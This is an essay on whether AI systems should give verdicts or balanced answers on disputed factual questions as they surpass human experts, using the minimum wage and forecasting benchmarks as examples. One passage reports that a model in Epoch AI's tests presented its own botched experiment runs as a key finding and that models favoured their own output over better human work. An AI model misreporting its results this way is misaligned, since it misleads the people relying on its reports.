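# Does the case for AI neutrality on disputed facts weaken when AI becomes more reliable than human experts?

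## What AI neutrality means and why reliability matters to it

Informed people disagree about some of the factual questions that people ask AI systems, such as whether a tax cut paid for itself, how a virus first reached humans, or how a higher minimum wage affects jobs. Many people think the AI should answer such questions by laying out the evidence and the main positions, and leave the conclusion to the user. This policy is epistemic neutrality, and an answer that follows it is a balanced answer. The alternative is a verdict, which gives the position the AI judges to be true or most probable. A verdict need not be confident. "Probably yes, about 65%" is a verdict, and so is a long literature survey that ends with "on balance, yes."

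The policy applies to contested empirical questions, which are questions about how the world is that informed people or political camps disagree on. Most public argument about neutral AI concerns something wider. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and AI companies have tuned their models using their own neutrality tests. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a politically neutral answer as one that opposing sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. They chose issues that depend on values, asking whether people favor carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing. Epistemic neutrality applies to factual questions, and it depends on what an answer contains rather than how people receive it.

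Neutrality in this sense allows an AI to give some positions more room than others. Under Wikipedia's rules for a neutral point of view, reproduced in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), editors should not state seriously contested claims as facts, but they should state uncontested facts plainly and avoid a false impression of parity between views. Deciding which claims are contested takes judgment. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) thinks it would be tiresome to hedge constantly about the shape of the earth, yet would include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them.

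### An example: the minimum wage and jobs

Does a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduce employment? "Moderate" here means a rise like the one from $7.25 to $9 an hour, about 24%, that the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center once asked its US panel of economists about. "Reduce employment" means that low-wage workers hold fewer jobs than they otherwise would have. The question is hard to answer mostly because nobody observes how many jobs they would have held without the rise.

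In theory, a minimum wage can lower or raise employment. If labor costs more, employers should buy less of it. But some employers have enough market power that hiring one more worker means paying the existing ones more too, so they hire fewer people than a competitive market would. IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages* explains that a minimum wage can raise employment in such cases. Economists express the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in the minimum wage. With the 24% rise, the affected group would lose 2.4% of its jobs at an elasticity of −0.1 and 7.2% at −0.3.

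Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, computes a median own-wage elasticity of −0.02 across 27 state minimum wage increases since 2010. This elasticity is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in pay that the law produced. At the median, a 10% rise in affected workers' pay corresponds to a drop in employment of only 0.2%.

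David Neumark and Antonio Rodriguez-Lopez have challenged as fragile earlier findings by Dube and coauthors that minimum wage increases have almost no effect on jobs. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), a commentary from a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, puts Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's average estimate, by eye, at around 1% fewer jobs. It also explains why the two sides disagree. One of Dube's studies looked for effects on jobs paying between $4 below the new minimum and $5 above it, and the critics reply that a business that closes also eliminates better-paid jobs. Dube measures jobs relative to population, but the critics answer that people may leave a state because of the wage rise, so the adjustment could hide some of the job losses. The estimates also turn more negative when California and New York are given less weight. The economist Jonathan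 Roth has suggested that declines already under way before the increases may be a bigger problem for the new paper than its charts imply. The two sides disagree about what to count and what to compare it with, so better arithmetic would not settle these disputes.

A balanced answer might run like this:

> Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Simple supply and demand predicts job losses, but where employers have power over wages, a higher minimum can leave employment unchanged or raise it. One group of researchers, studying US state increases, finds effects close to zero. Another finds losses and argues that the near-zero results depend on which workers the studies count and how they weight the states. Larger increases carry a greater risk of job losses than small ones.

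And a verdict:

> There is about a 70% chance that a rise of this size would eliminate less than 1% of low-wage workers' jobs, if any. The main reason for doubt is that the estimates depend on the choice of comparison.

The wording and the 70% are invented for illustration, and an AI that read the evidence differently might give the opposite verdict. The second answer is a verdict because a reader can later judge it right or wrong. The balanced answer can also go wrong, though less visibly. Stray lists ways to mislead using only true statements, including omission, cherry-picking and slanted framing, and any of these could make a survey of the minimum-wage literature misleading.

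In this example, the size of the effect matters more than its sign. The Kent Clark Center asked its panel whether the rise would make it "noticeably" harder for low-skilled workers to find a job. David Cutler of Harvard expected it to be a bit harder but hesitated over that word. Whether the rise would be good policy is a different question, which the panel voted on separately. In that vote, Austan Goolsbee of Chicago remarked that the answer depends on one's "social welfare function," meaning how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

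### Four arguments for neutrality

The argument from fallibility, which goes back to John Stuart Mill's discussion of infallibility, is that an AI should stay neutral because it may be wrong. A user who gets only a verdict adopts any mistake in it, while a user who sees the evidence for each position has some chance of catching the mistake. This argument depends on how reliable the AI is, because the more often the AI is right, the fewer mistakes there are to catch.

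According to the argument from autonomy, people should decide for themselves what to believe, and an AI that gives them conclusions does this for them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, but says that neutrality still promotes people's autonomy to make decisions. The autonomy argument doesn't depend on how reliable the AI is, so it can be made even against an AI that never errs.

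The argument from mass influence starts from scale. A columnist who misjudges the minimum wage misleads some readers, whereas a popular AI may give much the same answer to everyone who asks. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade. The argument depends on reliability only in part. If the fear is of one error reaching millions of people at once, a more reliable AI makes the event rarer. If the fear is that whoever trains the system can move a whole electorate, accuracy does little to calm it. (Nor can the argument sensibly demand zero influence. An AI trained never to change anyone's mind would, as Stray points out, have to avoid repeating good arguments.)

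The argument from political legitimacy is that citizens who disagree need some sources of information that all of them accept. Stray and colleagues see the purpose of neutrality as earning trust from both sides, and they have evidence that balance can earn approval. When 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues, opposing sides differed by less than 5% on average in their approval of the balanced answers. Those were questions of value, so the result may not apply to people who think the facts are on their side. The legitimacy argument doesn't depend on how reliable the AI is. Stray bases it on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, whatever the merits of the views, and a source can lose one side's trust by giving correct answers.

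Greater AI reliability can make an argument for neutrality harder to defend even if none of the argument's premises concern reliability. When an AI stays neutral, users miss out on true beliefs that they would have gained from its verdict and don't reach on their own. This loss is close to nothing if the AI is right little more often than its users, but it grows as the AI improves. Someone who defends neutrality on grounds of autonomy or legitimacy then has to say how much of this loss to accept.

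### More reliable than whom?

Reliability is the share of questions of a given kind that a source gets right. A claim that an AI is reliable enough to give verdicts therefore needs to specify the kind of question and the person or group the AI has to beat. People discussing this easily confuse three thresholds.

An AI passes the user threshold when it gets more of the relevant questions right than the person asking. For most people and most technical questions, this standard is not demanding. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes a significant gap between expert and public opinion on climate change, vaccines and economics. Wherever the experts are right, an AI that only repeated their views would be more accurate than a large part of the public.

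This threshold already matters to the fallibility argument, because users who don't get the AI's fallible verdict must rely on their own fallible conclusions. Suppose that people who read balanced answers reach the right conclusion on 60 questions out of 100, and that the AI's verdicts would be right on 75. A developer who withholds the verdicts to avoid the AI's 25 mistakes leaves users with 40. This calculation is crude, since it ignores users who read both the verdict and the evidence and catch some of the 25 mistakes, and it treats all mistakes as equally bad. But it shows that the AI's fallibility alone doesn't justify withholding its verdicts. A defender of neutrality must also claim that people will do at least as well without them.

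An AI meets the reporting threshold when it is accurate about what experts think, how they divide, and how sure they are. It can do this without being better at economics than any economist, and when it says "most specialists think so," the claim's authority comes from the specialists. Even this kind of reporting is hard on the minimum wage. The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute gives its reading of the literature in the title *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*. Neumark (2026), in *Minimum Wage*, holds that most credible evidence shows lower employment among low-skill workers. One can reach either summary from the same studies by deciding which ones deserve to count. A Hoover Institution lecture (2022) collects rival summaries of this sort and complains that economists "can't even agree on what we disagree about."

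Once an AI passes the expert threshold, meaning it gets more questions right than the experts do, its answers become harder to check. Below the threshold, anyone who doubts an answer can compare it with the best human opinion, and if the two differ, the AI is probably wrong. That inference is no longer safe above the threshold, because an AI that is more reliable than the experts must sometimes disagree with them and be right. A malfunctioning AI would also disagree with them. Suppose a panel of economists expects almost no job losses from a minimum wage rise to $9, and the AI predicts losses of 4%. Either the AI has found something the economists missed or it has made an error they would not make, and no one better placed than the economists is available to say which. Later events won't settle the question the way an election result settles a forecast, because no one can observe the same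 state without the wage rise.

An AI need not reach the three thresholds in a fixed order. It could predict employment better than economists do while misstating what economists believe. It may also outperform specialists on one kind of question and do worse than they do on a related one, so any claim that an AI has crossed the expert threshold is a claim about a particular domain.

### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

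Epistemic deference is believing something because a better-placed source says so. People defer to doctors and engineers all the time. The strongest early statement that they should one day defer to machines, and on nearly everything, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on page 211 of *Superintelligence* (2014). By a superintelligence he means an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. His "principle of epistemic deference" packs an argument into two sentences, and it comes apart as follows:

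1. A future superintelligence's beliefs are "(probably, on most topics) more likely than ours to be true."
2. If a source's beliefs are more likely than ours to be true, we should defer to its opinion.
3. Therefore we should defer to the superintelligence's opinion "whenever feasible."

Bostrom asserts the first premise and the conclusion. The second premise he leaves to the word "therefore."

He hedges the parts of the argument he wrote out. "Probably, on most topics" makes the first premise a likelihood with exceptions, and he gives one in an endnote: people may know better than the machine what they are thinking at a given moment, if it cannot scan brains. (He adds in the same note that a superintelligence with access to our opinions could even judge for us when to trust them.) "Whenever feasible" allows for cases in which people cannot learn the machine's opinion or cannot act on it.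 The second premise has no hedge, and philosophers of autonomy and authority dispute it. Even if a source is right more often than I am, that does not obviously settle what I should do with my own reasons, or whether I have grounds to believe the source is superior.

The principle has two limits in a debate about neutrality. First, the word "ours" leaves unclear which threshold applies. If it means "mine," the first premise is already true of many sources, including any competent economist. If it means "humanity's, experts included," the premise is true only of a source that meets the expert threshold on most topics at once. Second, the principle concerns what people should believe, not how an AI should answer them. Someone could accept all of it and still want AI systems to withhold verdicts on disputed facts, for the sake of legitimacy or because of how a single source of opinion might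 affect public life. Bostrom used the principle for a different purpose, to argue for handing over part of the choice of a superintelligence's final goals to the superintelligence itself.

A debate about disputed facts can start from the narrower premise that an AI is more reliable than human experts in some domain, even if it is not superintelligent. Some arguments for neutrality may weaken more than others in that domain, so the question is which ones lose force and by how much.

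## What it takes to surpass human experts, and where AI has done so

Anyone who claims that AI has surpassed human experts should specify the domain, which experts the AI beat, what tools and time each side had, and how performance was scored. Changing any of these can change which side wins.

Subject specialists are not always the best forecasters. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected checkable predictions from political and economic specialists and found them barely better than random guesses. Tetlock later identified a small group of skilled forecasters, whom he called superforecasters. Specialists can do better than his early results suggest, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject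 specialists were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions in a 2022 tournament. An AI that matches superforecasters is therefore probably about as accurate as typical specialists on short-range questions. It could still be less accurate than the best specialist, or than a panel, because averaging several people's estimates cancels some of their individual errors.

Whether AI surpasses human experts depends partly on how much time each gets. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. If each side gets an hour, the AI has a huge advantage. The advantage shrinks if the human gets a week and an AI assistant, which top forecasters already use. Human experts increasingly work with AI, so the standard AI must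 meet to surpass them rises as the tools improve.

The quality of the evidence depends mostly on how the truth becomes known. A proof settles a mathematical question, and later events settle a forecast, as when an election shows who won. A resolving question is one whose answer later becomes known in a way all sides accept. The effect of a minimum wage on jobs becomes known slowly, if at all, and the answer is open to dispute. In medicine, a biopsy can settle a disputed diagnosis in days, while the long-term effects of a diet may stay in dispute for decades. A randomized trial can settle whether a drug works, because the patients who didn't get it show what would have happened without it. States' minimum wages aren't assigned at random, so their effect on jobs can't be tested this way.

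### Questions settled by proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing The Verge, records that people using Anthropic's model Claude found a proof in November 2026, after generations of mathematicians had failed to. On a question like this, it doesn't matter whether we compare the AI with typical experts, the best expert or a panel, because none of them had an answer.

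One proof doesn't show how reliable the AI is, because it leaves out how many attempts failed first. This hardly matters in mathematics, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, or write it in a formal language and have a program such as Lean confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the original problem. But if an AI produced ninety-nine bad proofs and one good one, mathematicians could find the good one and settle the question without trusting the AI. The same success rate on a question about the minimum wage would make the AI's answers worthless, because no checker could pick out the good one.

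### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts come as probabilities, so counting right and wrong answers is too crude. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect, and lower is better.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same ten events, five of which occur. Ana says 50% every time, so she is always off by 0.5 and her score is 0.5² = 0.25. Ben says 90% for five of the events, four of which occur, and 10% for the other five, one of which occurs. He is off by 0.1 on eight events, which adds 0.01 each to his total, and by 0.9 on the other two, which adds 0.81 each. His total is 1.70, so his score, the average over the ten events, is 0.17.

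Ana is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events she gave 50% occurred, but her forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Ben's do, so he beats her easily even though he is overconfident, since the events he gave 90% occurred only 80% of the time. Had he said 80% and 20% instead, his score would have improved to 0.16. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, so outperforming someone on it means doing better on the two combined.

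ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI with superforecasters, converts Brier scores into an index where higher is better by taking the square root of the score, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. Ana would get 50 and Ben about 59. As of October 2026, Harford gives 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. Both top scores are much closer to Ana's 50 than to a perfect 100.

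### How ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench on events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have learned the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026). Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, from forecasting sites and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket. These more often concern one-off events, for which a forecaster can't simply look up how often such things happen.

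The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who made their predictions once, in July 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters and the latest models answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price from the forecaster's squared error, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. On the market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100, for an adjusted score of about −0.017.

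At the time of that earlier post, superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute projected that the models would match them around November 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. They included systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, and the top one came from the company Cassi AI. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyze the reasoning and produce a final answer.

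On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median, which no named system had done before. Its adjusted score was about −0.022, by Dominus's calculation, so it beat the market by slightly more than the superforecasters had on the different, earlier questions they answered. On dataset questions, AI had matched the superforecasters in May, and by July a preliminary ranking placed 17 submissions ahead of them.

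"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker finding than "equal." For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems the p-values were 0.14 to 0.16. Those systems could be somewhat worse than superforecasters without the data showing it. The institute describes the results as better evidence of parity than of AI being ahead.

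### The old human baseline and the market prices

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the outcome, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays at its July 2024 level. It also argues that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, although discussion and updating normally improve forecasts. An earlier piece, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, reports the superforecasters' concern that ForecastBench tests several AI systems every two weeks, and with enough attempts one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

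These objections weaken any claim that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters. They give less support to the older view that AI is far behind, because many separate systems now score close to the human score. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had faced an easier or harder mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have published the results.

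The objection about prices is more serious. Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and a system can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus shows that ForecastBench's own baseline models score 51.5 on the index without the price, hardly better than Ana, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Of the 527 AI and human entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given.

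Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close to demonstrably beating it. Neither passes a strict correction for running 527 tests at once, though Dominus argues that the correction is less necessary because others had singled out these two before the analysis began. The superforecasters also had the market prices, so the prices didn't give AI an unfair advantage, but they did pull everyone toward the same numbers, which makes parity easier to reach. Still, Cassi's score of 76.6 on market questions in August, against the superforecasters' 75.6, is well above the score for copying the prices.

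Most general-purpose models have not matched the experts. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, finds that across 25 ForecastBench rounds these models, even the larger ones, added almost nothing to a liquid market price. Superforecasters added an order of magnitude more, although that figure comes from a single round. A user who asks an ordinary chatbot about a coming election is therefore not using the system that matched the experts. The gap may not last. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialized ones.

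### AI against professionals on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same live questions in the same months, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combines the ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of ten top bots into another. In spring 2026, the two teams had 99 questions in common, on subjects ranging from elections to company news. This is a cleaner test than ForecastBench, but it has fewer questions.

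*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score for each season. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
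| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no sign of catching up through mid-2025, but they had nearly caught up by spring 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance, so the last two rows don't show that the bots are still gaining.

How humans and bots compare depends heavily on whether one looks at individuals or teams. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, yet the bot team almost drew with the professional team. In summer, four professionals outscored every bot. Someone could therefore cite the same tournament to show that humans are still ahead, using the individual rankings, or that bots have reached parity, using the team results.

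Open competitions show similar results, though luck plays a larger part in them. On August 20, 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first place, a result that de Neufville compares to an exhibition match. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans, but the Metaculus results so far support only "equal."

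### Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will stop at about this level. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they argue that much of what happens in the world is unpredictable, and that people already forecast the rest nearly as well as possible. They conclude that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

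The prediction stands so far, because it allows AI to catch up and the tests have shown nothing more than that. AI also hasn't faced the opponent the prediction describes. The superforecasters on ForecastBench worked mostly alone, and the Metaculus team is a statistical combination of ten people's forecasts. The tests also mix geopolitics with finance and other subjects. A July post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else.

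But the prediction has become riskier than it looked in mid-2025, when the bots trailed by 20 points. If humans really are near the ceiling, AI scores should level off near the human score. Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may provide a further test. It compares political scientists' probabilities for six political events with those of three AI forecasting systems, and their accuracy can be judged as the events resolve.

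A forecaster can also be consistently wrong about one subject despite a good average across many. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters put only a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, that year. Events given a 5% chance sometimes happen, so one miss proves little, but Alexander reports that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year.

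### Simple facts and open-ended research

Doing well on hard questions doesn't guarantee doing well on easy ones. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, shortly before the US midterm elections, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

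Informed people agree on the answers to these questions, and a clerk at an election office should get nearly all of them right. The test therefore sets a modest human standard, which some ordinary chatbots fail to meet. These failures are consistent with the forecasting results, which came mainly from specialized systems that run long searches before answering. But a developer can't conclude from a forecasting record that its chatbot is reliable about whatever people ask, because AI can do well on questions that are hard for people and still fail on easy ones.

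Research work is closer to answering a contested empirical question, which usually involves choosing which studies to trust and noticing when a result comes from a flaw in the method. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its staff's work, such as planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. That still counts as failure, because a person would have had to find and fix the remaining faults.

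In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Economists who disagree about the minimum wage often accuse one another of a subtler version of this error, mistaking an artifact of the method for a fact about the world.

Newer models have done better but have not met the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November and found that none reached the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred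 their own output to better human work, which is worrying in a system that has to weigh its own reading of the evidence against someone else's. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. Epoch set the standard itself and its tasks contain no labor economics, so this is indirect evidence about policy questions. Epoch's tasks still test the relevant kind of judgment more directly than a forecasting tournament does.

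### Policy effects such as the minimum wage

Suppose California is considering another rise in its minimum wage. "How many people will work in California's restaurants in December 2027?" is an ordinary forecasting question, and official statistics will provide the answer. "If California raises the wage, how many people will work there?" is a conditional one, and forecasts can be scored only if the rise goes through. But people arguing about the policy want to know how many jobs the rise itself would eliminate, which nobody can observe.

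A correct answer to the conditional question can mislead about the causal one. In Alexander's example, a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so its victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. Similarly, if legislatures tend to raise the minimum wage in good times, a forecaster could correctly predict that employment will be higher after a rise, even if the rise eliminates jobs.

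AI's record gets weaker as questions move from ordinary forecasts to conditional and then causal ones. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was ahead of the average smart person. For causal forecasts there is hardly any record. One approach is to have the AI make many conditional forecasts, holding more and more background circumstances fixed, until only the policy differs. At least one company already does something like this, but no study shows how well it works.

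The institute's researchers have found a way to start measuring how well AI systems forecast causal effects. They use Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, so they can observe a causal effect directly and score an AI's forecast of it. This should show how much skill systems lose when they move from ordinary forecasts to causal ones, at least inside the game. Whether they lose the same amount in a real economy is an open question.

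Strong results in Freeciv also wouldn't settle the dispute between Dube and his critics over which jobs to count and which places to compare. An AI with an excellent record of predicting next year's employment figures has earned some trust in its employment forecasts. But how much of a change in employment to attribute to the law depends on the choice of comparison, and employment figures can't show which choice is right.

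## How far the argument from fallibility weakens

People who want AI to stay neutral because it may be wrong rely on a short argument:

1. The AI is often wrong on contested questions.
2. Users will adopt its verdict.
3. A balanced answer would leave them wrong less often.
4. So the AI should not give a verdict.

Greater reliability directly weakens the first premise, though more slowly on contested questions than an AI's average score suggests. It barely affects the second. How far the argument weakens depends mostly on the third premise, which compares how well informed people are with and without the AI's verdict. Even an AI that is often wrong may leave them better informed.

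### Do users adopt the verdict?

People readily follow AI advice and are poor at telling good advice from bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one did so no more often. Contested questions usually resemble the second condition, because people who discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot, for example, don't learn the correct answer afterward.

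Access to AI answers also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about small visual details in films because the AI they used nearly always got these questions wrong. In one study, participants said "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with access to it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

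However, people are much more likely to hold prior views about taxes or vaccines than about the color of a uniform in a film. Even on plain factual claims, people resist AI answers more than these experiments suggest. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed participants AI answers that were always correct and cited a source. Participants' accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 80.0%, so a fifth of their final judgments still went against a correct answer, sometimes because they had misread which side the AI's answer supported. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who thought a question was hard for a chatbot tended to reject its answer even when it was right, and contested questions are likely to look hard.

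The second premise is therefore true for some users and some questions. Where it is false, wrong verdicts do less harm than the argument assumes, but the benefit of correct verdicts is also smaller.

Reliability could also make the premise truer. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, warns that a strong track record may lead users to think an AI is infallible and has already considered whatever they know. They would then catch fewer of its mistakes than of a human expert's. If so, an improving AI makes fewer mistakes, but users miss a larger share of them. Users can still be misled less often, since an AI that is wrong 5% of the time can't mislead them on more than 5% of questions.

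### What users lose without the verdict

If users reach the right conclusion on 70 questions out of 100 after reading balanced answers, and the AI would be right on 95, withholding its verdicts seems to leave them with 25 fewer right answers.

This calculation overstates the loss, because people adopt only some of the verdicts they hear. The fair comparison is between people who read a balanced answer and people who hear a verdict. An experiment on COVID-19 allows a rough estimate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or skeptical views to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. After questioning two AI advisers who argued opposite sides, participants were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2%. After questioning a single adviser who argued for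 one side, they were right 60.0% of the time, slightly less than before.

At first sight this is good evidence for neutrality. But the researchers assigned the lone adviser its side at random, so it was right only about half the time, no better than a coin. Their session counts allow a separate calculation for right and wrong advisers. With a right adviser, about 84% of participants' final judgments were correct, and with a wrong one, about 37%. For an adviser who is right a share *r* of the time, that gives

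participants' accuracy ≈ 84% × *r* + 37% × (1 − *r*).

A lone adviser that is right about 70% of the time would bring participants to the same 70% they reached after hearing both sides. If the adviser is right less often, people do better hearing both sides. If it is right 95% of the time, it would bring them to about 82%, so withholding its advice would leave them 12 points lower, about half the gap that the simple calculation suggested. The break-even point is higher for participants with mainstream views (about 74%) than for skeptics (about 63%), mainly because a wrong adviser misled the mainstream group more often.

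These estimates come from one experiment with an old model, GPT-4o. The lone adviser argued for an assigned position, whereas an AI giving a verdict reports its own judgment, and people might follow an adviser more readily if they knew it was usually right. Two advocates who answer questions over three rounds also give people more information than a paragraph of balanced text does, so this difference probably makes neutrality look better than it is.

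On unfamiliar subjects, an AI may not need to be as accurate to outperform people who have heard both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Hearing both sides raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate, again assigned to either side, did not raise it. Many participants were still wrong after hearing both sides, but the researchers had arranged for about half of all participants to start with a mistaken general belief, so 57.6% does not measure how accurate the public would be.

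Balanced answers can also mislead people. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites science communication research which found that presenting a settled question as a two-sided debate makes people underestimate how much scientists agree. If a more reliable AI settles some questions that are now open, balanced answers will mislead people in this way on more questions.

### When the AI and the experts disagree

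An AI that is 95% reliable on average is generally less reliable than that on the questions where people want to know whom to believe, yet the argument so far depends on the two figures being the same. The AI's superiority matters when it contradicts the experts, but much of its good record comes from questions on which they give the same answer as it does, where the user gains little from having the AI as well.

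Take yes/no questions, and let "the experts" mean whatever answer most of them give. Call the AI's error rate e_A, the experts' error rate e_H, and the share of questions that both get wrong c. Because there are only two answers, one side must be right whenever they disagree. The experts alone are wrong on a share e_H − c of all questions, and the AI alone is wrong on a share e_A − c. The two shares together make up all the disagreements, so the AI is right in this fraction of them:

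(e_H − c) / (e_A + e_H − 2c)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 questions in three invented cases.

| | AI wrong | Experts wrong | Both wrong | They disagree | AI right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 50 | 100 | 5 | 140 | 95 (68%) | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |
| Harder questions, independent errors | 250 | 300 | 75 | 400 | 225 (56%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |
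| Mostly shared errors | 50 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 60 (86%) | 40 of 930 (4.3%) |

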